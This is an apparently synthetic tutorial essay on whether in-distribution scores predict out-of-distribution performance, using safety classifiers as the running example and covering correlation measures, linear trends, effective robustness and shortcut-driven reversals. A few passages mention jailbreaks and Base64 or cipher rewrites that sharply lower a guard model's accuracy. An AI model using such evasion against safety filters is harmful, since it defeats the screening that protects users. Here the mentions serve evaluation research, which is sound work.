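# Does in-distribution performance predict out-of-distribution robustness? Statistical inference from few model families

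## In-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, model families and correlation

A machine learning model's in-distribution (ID) performance is its score on test data from the same source as its training data. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is its score on data from a source that differs in some stated way. Whether ID performance predicts OOD performance is an old question that has practical importance in AI safety. Suppose a team is choosing a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to screen what users send to a chatbot. The team has ID scores for several candidates, but users will send kinds of text that none of the candidates has been tested on. The team wants to know whether the candidate with the best ID score will also perform best on that text.

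The team could test the candidates directly if it had labelled samples of that future text, but such samples are often very hard to get (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). As a shortcut, people take a handful of models with scores on both familiar and shifted data and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is high, they conclude that a model with a good ID score will also have a good OOD score. However, the models often come from far fewer developers than there are models.

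Some recent scores give reason for caution. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, which are language models used as safety classifiers, from nine series. Each was scored on user prompts and on reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The measure was F1, which is high only when a classifier catches most of the unsafe text without flagging much of the safe text. PolyGuard-8B scored highest on prompts, with 91.17 out of 100. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored highest on traces, with 84.26, but was only fourth on prompts.

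A team that picked PolyGuard-8B by its prompt score would have lost less than two points on traces. A team that chose WildGuard over Octopus for its lead of about four points on prompts (86.37 against 82.59) would have lost about twenty points on traces (59.63 against 80.10).

Prompts are only loosely in-distribution here. Developers train most guard models on prompts and final answers, but the prompts in *TRACE* do not come from each model's own training source. Traces are also not new to one of the nine series, Qwen3Guard, because its developers included the output of reasoning models in its training data.

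### What the terms cover

Fomin (2026) provides a cleaner pair of ID and OOD scores in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, to detect malicious prompts in 18 datasets. The score was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the pooled AUC fell to 0.912.

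This is probably because the probe had partly learned to recognise datasets. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so anything that identifies a text as, say, an Enron email also reveals its label. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

The team needs to know how the candidates rank, but Fomin's result concerns only the level of their scores. If every candidate lost the same eight points, their ranking would not change.

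Yu and colleagues define a distribution shift as any difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels, P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). That covers almost any difference, so here "shift" means the change from the ID data to one OOD test set. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs handle the shift from short inputs to long ones badly. The simplest probe in their comparison averages its score over every token, so a short harmful passage counts for little inside a long document. New designs handled long inputs better, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved.

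A model has no single OOD score, because the score depends on the test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model got 86.0% on one OOD test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Even a good OOD score may not carry over to the data the model will be used on.

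Safety classifiers include probes and guard models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model that labels a prompt or response as safe, controversial or unsafe. Evaluators do a related job, grading another model's output. Some are ordinary language models instructed to act as judges. Others are reward models, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers to score the quality of any answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than a hundred reward models in *RewardBench 2*.

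A model family is a group of models that share a developer, a base model or a training recipe, so their scores tend to be similar. For example, the Qwen Team built the three sizes of Qwen3Guard on its Qwen3 language models. In Wu and colleagues' results, those three scored 71.79, 72.04 and 75.73 on reasoning traces, while scores across all the models tested ranged from 24.34 to 84.26. The three Qwen3Guard scores are too close together to count as three independent pieces of evidence.

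Models in the same family only tend to score alike, though. Meta's five LlamaGuard models scored between 24.34 and 63.67 on the same test. How to define a family is also a choice. NVIDIA built NemotronGuard on Meta's Llama-3.1, so it belongs with LlamaGuard if models are grouped by base model, but not if they are grouped by developer.

A model's family can also bias its score when another language model does the grading. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own provider or family.

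### Scoring well on shifted data and noticing it

OOD performance is how accurately a model labels shifted data. It is easy to confuse with OOD detection, which the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes as identifying such samples and rejecting them instead of making overconfident predictions.

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tie the two tasks to different kinds of shift. When the inputs change but the possible labels stay the same (covariate shift), researchers usually test whether the model still labels the inputs correctly. When inputs come from new categories (semantic shift), none of the model's labels is correct, so the model should decline to choose one. Their example is a food classifier shown a selfie.

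Safety classifiers can perform badly on OOD text even when that text is easy to detect as OOD. Wu and colleagues tested an attack that rewrites a harmful prompt in Base64 or a Caesar cipher, and PolyGuard-8B's F1 on reasoning traces fell to 15.25, which is very poor OOD performance. An OOD detector could still succeed by flagging the encoded text as unlike its training data and passing it to a human, without classifying the request as harmful or harmless. The correlations discussed here all concern OOD performance.

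### Five invented families and three coefficients

The standard way to compare in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance is a scatter plot. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one distribution, tested each on new data from that distribution and on data from another, and plotted the two scores against each other. Their experiments involved more than 3,000 models, while studies of safety classifiers often have only a handful.

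The small dataset below is invented to imitate the second situation. Each row is one safety classifier from a different family, with its accuracy on an ID and an OOD test set.

| Family | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID minus mean | OOD minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.058 | −0.074 | 0.004292 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.66 | −0.028 | −0.024 | 0.000672 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.002 | −0.044 | −0.000088 |
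| D | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.001472 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.052 | 0.096 | 0.004992 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean ID accuracy is 0.898 and the mean OOD accuracy is 0.684. Take each family's distance from the two means, multiply the two distances, and add up the products, which gives 0.01134. Then scale by the spread of each column. The squared distances add up to 0.00788 for ID and 0.01932 for OOD, so

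r = 0.01134 / √(0.00788 × 0.01932) ≈ 0.92.

Families A and E account for more than four fifths of the 0.01134. This is normal for Pearson correlation, where the points at the ends of the range contribute most of the total.

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the accuracies. With 1 as the worst, the ID ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the OOD ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The ranks of families B and C each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2. With n families, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

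Kendall's coefficient compares the families in pairs, and five families make ten pairs. In nine of them, the family with the higher ID accuracy also has the higher OOD accuracy. In the other (B and C), it does not, so the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. This is lower than Spearman's coefficient only because the two measure the same single swap on different scales.

The rank measures, Spearman and Kendall, are insensitive to the size of the gaps between scores. If family E's OOD accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.99, both would stay the same, while Pearson would fall to 0.81 because the points would lie less close to a line. Pearson can also be below 1 when the models are in perfect order, because the relation is curved. Reporting all three, as *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) does when it compares a judge's ratings with human ones, takes little extra work and shows whether the answer depends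 on the choice of measure.

Subtracting 0.30 from every OOD accuracy leaves all three coefficients unchanged, even though family A now gets only 31% right. A high correlation is therefore compatible with every classifier being useless on the shifted data. Some studies define robustness as the drop from the ID score to the OOD score, which differs from both OOD accuracy and correlation. The coefficients also don't depend on how many test questions were used to measure each accuracy, or on whether B and C are fine-tunes of the same base model.

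### From five families to all families

The r of 0.92 is exact for the five families measured, but people want a conclusion about all the families it should apply to, including ones that no developer has built yet. The five are a sample from that population, and a different five would have given a different r.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in a correlation estimated from a sample. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the population's true value in 95% of repeated samples. Small samples give wide intervals, and the standard interval for the five invented families runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. Even this interval assumes that the families are roughly random draws, but in practice researchers test released models that they can afford to run.

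What the procedure resamples also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers 30 variants of language-model judges that decide whether phone-operating agents completed their tasks. Judges with a higher F1 tended to rank the agents more as humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.92. That interval comes from resampling groups of tasks, so it shows how much the correlation could change with other tasks, but not with other judges. To check how much the result depends on the judges, the study separately leaves out one underlying model or judging method at a time.

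### Four claims from one plot

People use a plot like the invented one to support at least four claims, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim is that the relation is positive, meaning that families with better ID scores tend to have better OOD scores across the population. This claim covers only the direction of the relation, so it allows many exceptions. A team choosing between B and C by ID accuracy, for example, would still pick the wrong one.

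Calling the relation strong is a further claim that the correlation is high in the population, and a high sample correlation is not enough to establish that. Malik and colleagues have a better basis than most for such a claim. Across 113 reward models, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between the average benchmark score and the results when each reward model picked the best of 16 candidate answers.

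The team mainly wants to predict the OOD accuracy of a new family. The best-fitting line through the five invented data points rises 1.44 percentage points in OOD accuracy for every percentage point of ID accuracy. It predicts an OOD accuracy of about 0.72 for a new family with an ID accuracy of 0.92. But family C sits almost five percentage points below the line, so an error of that size for the new family would not be surprising. The prediction also assumes that the new family resembles the old ones and faces the same shift.

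Malik and colleagues ran into this sort of limit when they used 17 reward models to steer the training of another language model rather than to pick answers. If a reward model had a different lineage from the model being trained, a top benchmark score often brought no improvement, so the 0.87 correlation found for picking answers did not carry over to training.

The last claim is that there is no relation. People tend to make it when a coefficient is small or not statistically significant, which is usually a mistake. With few families, a coefficient near zero is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. Showing that a relation is absent or negligible requires an interval narrow enough to rule out any relation large enough to matter, and that takes far more data than showing that a strong relation is positive.

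There are three views of what plots of in-distribution (ID) against out-of-distribution (OOD) scores mean. The first is that ID performance predicts OOD performance, because the two scores fall close to a line across many models and many shifts. The second is that the relation depends on the shift, and that under some shifts the models with better ID scores have worse OOD scores. The third, more sceptical view is that a few model families cannot show which of these is true, however high the correlation among them.

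## The view that in-distribution performance predicts out-of-distribution performance

This view grew out of work between 2018 and 2020, when several groups built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (labelled photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SQuAD (questions about short texts). The groups followed the original procedures closely, but small differences in the data still changed accuracy substantially, as Miller and colleagues note in their review of this work. Surprisingly, a model's accuracy on the new test set was almost a linear function of its accuracy on the old one.

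A re-collected test set is one of the mildest shifts, so the next step was to test harder ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. Seven of their shifts were natural, meaning the images were unedited. For each shift, they fitted a line to the 78 standard models, whose developers had not specifically tried to make them robust.

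The usual measure of such a fit is R², the share of the variance in OOD scores that the line explains. For a single straight line, R² is the square of the Pearson correlation. It was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 (the re-collected test set), 0.95 on ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes), and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. Taori and colleagues attribute the 0.83 mostly to categories that match ImageNet's poorly, and partly to small test sets.

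They also tested 86 models whose developers had tried to make them robust, for example by training on distorted images. Most of these techniques gave no extra robustness to the natural shifts, so the models that used them still fell on the line.

On one natural shift, ImageNet-A, the models' accuracies did not fall on a single line. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, ImageNet-A accuracy rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy, so the plot bends sharply at ResNet-50.

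### Rescaling accuracy

These fits use rescaled accuracies because a straight line in raw accuracy can't continue past 100%. Miller and colleagues plot the probit of each accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. Taori and colleagues use the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)) for an accuracy x, which has a similar effect.

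If the OOD probit is always half the ID probit, three models with ID accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% have OOD accuracies of 50%, 69.1% and 84.1%. From the first model to the second, ID accuracy rises by 34.1 points and OOD accuracy by 19.1, or 0.56 OOD points per ID point. From the second to the third, the rises are 13.6 and 15.0 points, or 1.1 OOD points per ID point. A plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy therefore bends upwards, although the same plot in probits is a straight line with a slope of one half.

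Rescaling leaves the Spearman and Kendall coefficients unchanged, but for the five invented families it raises Pearson from 0.92 to about 0.95.

### The line across many kinds of model

Miller and colleagues went beyond ImageNet, training models on five datasets and testing them under many shifts. Here are some of the fits they report, all on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
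|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (object poses) | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
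| iWildCam (wildlife), pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The last row is odd to list as a precise trend, since an R² of 0.536 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.73. The other rows are impressive, especially because the trends hold across varied models rather than one family of similar networks. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours and kernel machines fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the line but not off it (R² of 0.99 in each case).

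Earlier theory hadn't predicted this. It gave bounds of the form |ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d, where d is a distance between the two data distributions. When d is large, two models with equal ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracies and still satisfy the bound. For several of their shifts, Miller and colleagues make the much stronger conjecture that every model trained in the ordinary way on the ID training data has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the value the line gives.

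If that is right for a given shift, the team choosing a safety classifier can pick the model with the best ID score, because it will also be the best or nearly the best on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues add that someone who finds a line under one shift can reasonably expect lines under similar shifts.

They also report where the line fails. The worst case is Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images and the OOD images come from a hospital that was absent from training. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so a hospital that picked its model by ID accuracy alone could have ended up with a useless one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the relation, and heavy data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread without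 eliminating it.

The pattern also did not hold for some of the 19 artificial corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, or for iWildCam under a different split into training and test data. Among the corruptions, Gaussian noise had one of the weakest fits, with an R² of 0.44. On a few datasets, other researchers have found that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

### A simple model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues offer a toy model to explain why such different classifiers fall on one line. It has two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs with label +1 are normally distributed around a centre μ and inputs with label −1 around −μ, both with the same spread σ in every direction.

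A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by a list of weights θ, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. That total is itself normally distributed, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probit of its ID accuracy is then simply

probit(ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The shift changes the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ and the spread from σ to γσ. Here α rescales the useful signal, γ rescales the noise, and Δ is a random direction of length 1 in which the centre also moves. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

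probit(OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. Only the last term can move a classifier off the line. It depends on how much of the random direction Δ lies along that classifier's weights. With many dimensions, almost none of it does, because two unrelated directions are then nearly at right angles.

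Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the last term is no larger than (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d). With β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the bound at 95% probability is 0.43 probits in 10 dimensions, enough to obscure a linear trend, and 0.004 in 100,000 dimensions. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in simulations.

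This argument assumes that Δ is unrelated to θ. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a Δ that hurts some of them much more than others, and then the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can be far from linear. Pretraining on other data can also break the assumption. If that data contains information about the shift, the pretrained models may have higher OOD accuracy than the line predicts.

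The equal spread in every direction also matters, because if the original data vary more in some directions than in others, adding equal noise everywhere hurts classifiers by different amounts, depending on which directions they rely on. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

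The toy model predicted the result of a new experiment, which is decent evidence that it has captured something real. But Miller and colleagues say a full theory would also explain why fog gives a line and plain noise doesn't, and they leave that to future work.

### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, researchers can use it as a baseline. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on standard data and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points where the first lost only 5. To compare them fairly, they ask how far each model is above or below what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. Let β(x) now stand for the OOD accuracy that the line through the baseline models predicts at an ID accuracy of x. The effective robustness of a model f is

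ρ(f) = OOD accuracy(f) − β(ID accuracy(f)).

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. In the invented dataset, the probit line predicts an OOD accuracy of 71% for a classifier with an ID accuracy of 92%. A sixth classifier, F, with that ID accuracy but 78% accuracy on the shifted data would have an effective robustness of about 7 points. Family E also gets 78%, but the line predicts 77% for its ID accuracy of 95%, so its effective robustness is about 1 point. A researcher would want to know what F's developers did differently, but the team choosing a filter has no reason to prefer F to E, because both are right 78% of the time on the shifted data.

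Making a model worse can increase its effective robustness. Suppose the model from the rescaling example, with accuracies of 97.7% ID and 84.1% OOD, answered at random half the time. With two labels, its accuracies would fall to 73.9% and 67.1%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 62.5% at an ID accuracy of 73.9%, so the model would be 4.5 points above the line. Miller and colleagues mention this kind of mixing as an easy way to build models that are off the line.

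Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a robustness technique brings to a given model. On two tests that count a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 and −0.7 points. These models were above the line but, on average, less accurate on the shifted data than the ordinary models they came from.

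Among the more accurate models, the main ones above the line on the re-collected and similar test sets were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The gains were small, 1.1 to 2.1 points in the examples that Taori and colleagues single out, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

### When models have different training data

A baseline like this assumes that the ID test set is in-distribution for every model. That assumption fails for models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned web images instead of ImageNet's labels. CLIP models had remarkably high effective robustness on the usual plots. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that much of this came from the choice of ID test set.

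They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, and used ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. When they plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. When they plotted it against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models looked more robust. The models and their ImageNet-V2 scores were the same in both plots.

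A model scores lower on an "ID" test that doesn't match its training data, which moves its point to the left. Its OOD accuracy doesn't change, so the point lies above the line formed by the other models.

Shi and colleagues' repair is to use one ID test set for each source of training data and fit a plane instead of a line:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, expit is the inverse of the logit, and w₁, w₂ and b come from the fit. They tried this on 107 models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (another set of captioned images) or on a mixture of the two. Using two ID test sets instead of one raised R² from 0.216 to 0.982 on artistic renditions of objects and from 0.281 to 0.937 on sketches. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from about 6 points to zero.

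Adding a second predictor always improves the fit at least a little on the models used for fitting, so predictions for other models are a better test. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, adding the second predictor reduced the average error from 22.6 points to 2.6. But for LAION models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, it increased the error on sketches from 4.8 points to 7.5.

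Overall, this supports the view that ID performance predicts OOD performance. The apparent breakdown of the relation was mostly due to a mismatched ID test. But the method requires knowing what every model trained on, and Shi and colleagues accept that it doesn't directly apply to models with private training data. It also needs more models, because a plane has three parameters to estimate and five families leave very little data to check the fit.

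### Two testbeds from 2025

Later work found a less consistent relationship. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce 14 kinds of shift, such as heavy snow or a painted style, at five strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers. Across 16 of them, all trained on ImageNet with labels, ID and OOD accuracy were correlated, but how strongly depended on the shift and its strength. Rankings could also change with the strength of the shift. In a comparison of architectures under the painted style, the standard vision transformer (ViT) did best when the shift was weak and worst when it was strong.

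They also asked whether bigger models are more robust because of their size or only because they have better ID accuracy. In DeiT3, a single family of vision transformers in five sizes, they measured the partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, which is the correlation left after removing what ID accuracy explains linearly. It was −0.358, so at a given ID accuracy, larger models did no better OOD and if anything slightly worse. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that the larger models' better OOD accuracy comes from their better ID accuracy, which is consistent with the line.

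This number does not show a negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy. It is also weaker evidence than its reported significance suggests. Five data points alone would give a p-value of about 0.6, so Dünkel and colleagues presumably got a significant result by counting the same five models under many shifts and strengths.

Their published scores show the ID–OOD relation in this family more directly. From the smallest DeiT3 model to the largest, ImageNet accuracy is 81.3, 82.9, 83.7, 84.6 and 85.1%. Average accuracy at the strongest level of shift is 77, 78, 79, 80 and 81%, which gives a Pearson correlation of 0.98. But a CLIP model with an ImageNet accuracy of only 75.0% got 82% on the same shifted images, more than any of the DeiT3 models. CLIP had different training data, and a line fitted to the DeiT3 scores would predict a much lower accuracy for it on those images.

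Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, conclude that ID accuracy may not be a very good indicator of OOD accuracy. They tested 3,000 vision transformer architectures on eight OOD datasets and describe the Kendall correlations between ID and OOD performance as generally not very high. The correlation was highest on ImageNet-P, the mildest shift. The architectures with the best ID accuracy at each model size generally weren't the best on shifted data.

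Someone who believes in the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance has two good replies to the evidence from 3,000 models. The first is that these aren't separate models in the usual sense. Ho and colleagues trained none of them individually. They cut 1,000 out of each of three large networks, and each model inherits its weights from the network it came from.

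The other reply is that the scores covered a narrow range. Within the three groups, ID accuracy varied by only 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 percentage points. Miller and colleagues' lines extend over tens of points, and a relation can be very tight on that scale and still be little help in predicting which of two models with nearly equal ID accuracy will do better out of distribution. Still, a team choosing among the best available classifiers may well be comparing nearly equal models, and for that team Ho and colleagues' result is more relevant.

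### The argument for small studies

People who hold this view can argue that a few models should be enough to reveal the true relation if it is nearly linear. Suppose that R² across all the families of interest is 0.99, as in many of the CIFAR-10 results. By a standard approximation, five families drawn at random would then show a correlation above 0.9 about 98% of the time.

Looser relations can also produce high correlations. If the true correlation were 0.73, as for the iWildCam models trained from scratch, five random families would show a correlation above 0.9 roughly a quarter of the time. The argument therefore also depends on the earlier testbeds, which give a prior reason to think that tight lines are common.

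A small study can more easily refute the claim that models fall close to a line than support it. Family C in the invented dataset is about four points below the probit line. If its test sets were large enough to rule out measurement error, that one family would contradict a claim that every model is within one point of the line.

Relying on the earlier testbeds also means applying a result about image models to safety classifiers. The re-collected SQuAD test sets showed a linear trend for models that answer questions about text, so the pattern isn't confined to images. But Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to models trained on the same ID data, while guard models from different developers usually have different training data, much of it private. Some of the shifts that matter most for safety are also deliberate. People who write jailbreaks can try them on a classifier and keep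 the ones that get through, which makes the shift depend on the classifier in a way that the Gaussian model rules out.

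## The view that the relation depends on the shift and can reverse

Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model produces a linear relation between ID and OOD performance because its shift is unrelated to the features that the classifiers use. People who think the relation can reverse doubt that real shifts are like this. If a shift changes a feature that the models rely on, models with better ID performance can do worse OOD. The correlation under one shift is then a poor guide to the correlation under another, even if it was measured on thousands of models.

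### How a shortcut reverses the relation

Suppose a safety classifier uses two features of a prompt to label it harmful or harmless. One is what the prompt asks for, which points to the correct label 80% of the time on any data. The other is the prompt's style, which points to the correct label 90% of the time in the training data, because most harmful prompts there were elaborate role-plays and most harmless ones were plain questions. Then users start sending harmless role-plays and harmful requests in plain language, and style points to the correct label only 30% of the time. Researchers call a feature like style spurious, or a shortcut.

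When the two features agree, the classifier gives the label they point to. When they disagree, it follows style with probability q. If the features make their errors independently, then on ID data both are right for 72% of prompts, only the request is right for 8%, and only style is right for 18%. After the shift, these shares become 24%, 56% and 6%. So

ID accuracy = 0.72 + 0.08(1 − q) + 0.18q = 0.80 + 0.10q

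OOD accuracy = 0.24 + 0.56(1 − q) + 0.06q = 0.80 − 0.50q.

The last column below shows a milder shift, after which style is still right 85% of the time.

| Reliance on style (q) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, harsh shift | OOD accuracy, mild shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.25 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.0% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 42.5% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |

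For the same five classifiers, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is −1 under the harsh shift and +1 under the mild one. Testing a thousand such classifiers would not change either correlation, and the results under the mild shift would not show that the correlation is negative under the harsh one.

The relation can reverse even if style still predicts the label much better than chance after the shift. If style were right 70% of the time after the shift, OOD accuracy would fall from 80% to 70% as q rises. The relation reverses whenever the shortcut is more reliable than the stable feature on ID data but less reliable after the shift.

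The sign of the relation depends on the shift and also on whether the tested models differ mostly in general ability or in how much they use the shortcut. Suppose the classifiers all have q = 0.5, but one gets the request right 65% of the time and another 85%. Under the harsh shift, their ID accuracies are 77.5% and 87.5%, and their OOD accuracies are 47.5% and 57.5%. The relation is now positive, although both classifiers lose 30 points.

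Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a shortcut in a dataset of chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on similar images but can miss undiagnosed patients.

### One hundred runs of one model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found early evidence that ID accuracy may not predict OOD accuracy. They trained BERT, an early language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ID data.

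The OOD test set, HANS, contains sentences that a model can't handle with simple shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On these swapped examples, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Every run scored at least 93% on the word-overlap examples where the shortcut gives the right answer.

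The ID scores barely differ, so the OOD scores have hardly anything to correlate with, and this result isn't a reversal. The runs were also reasonably consistent on five of the six HANS categories. But the result shows that ID scores can fail to distinguish a model that has learned some grammar from one that hasn't. All 100 runs belong to one family under any definition, so a study that included a single BERT model would have got one of these OOD scores more or less at random.

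### Inverse correlations and how model selection hides them

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for reversals. Their main case is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relation. They produced 1,000 models by taking ten DenseNet-121 networks with different random seeds and retraining only the final layer of each, using ten more seeds and between one and ten passes through the data.

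In nearly all ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 final layers together, with a penalty that pushed each layer to use different features. These models covered a much wider range and showed the falling trend clearly, alongside a rising one. This pattern suggests that OOD accuracy climbs with ID accuracy up to a peak, then drops as the model overfits to the ID data.

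They then showed that the inverse trend is easy to miss. It disappeared when they kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one plot. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies.

Choosing models by ID score has the same effect. In the invented example with prompt style, a researcher who discards every classifier below 89% ID accuracy keeps only those with q of at least 0.9. None of these gets more than 35% right after the harsh shift, while one of the discarded classifiers gets 80% right. Teney and colleagues point to a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID performance and reported no correlation with OOD performance. The ID scores were all 98–99%, a range so narrow that a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

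The clearest trend on Camelyon17 comes from models that nobody would normally build, but Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five other datasets using ordinary training methods. On two of these, one of scientific papers and one of bird photographs, the best ID and OOD scores clearly came at different stages of training. They say they can't estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off is also not inevitable, because the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all of their models on both ID and OOD accuracy.

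The main evidence that reversals are rare comes from Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and used 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. As Teney and colleagues recount, none of the plots showed a falling line. Some showed a rising line, and others showed a vertical line, a horizontal line close to zero OOD accuracy, or no clear trend.

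With this many models and shifts, Wenzel and colleagues would probably have found some steep reversals if they were common in ordinary practice. Teney and colleagues reply that different architectures often behave alike, so even a large collection of them can cover only a small part of the possible range. For a team choosing a safety classifier, the vertical lines are nearly as bad as reversals, because the ID score doesn't help it choose. The team also couldn't use an average correlation over all the pairs to predict which pattern to expect.

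### Wrong labels in the training data

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify a more specific cause. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour was a clue to the label, made some of the labels wrong, and trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the correlation became negative when more were wrong.

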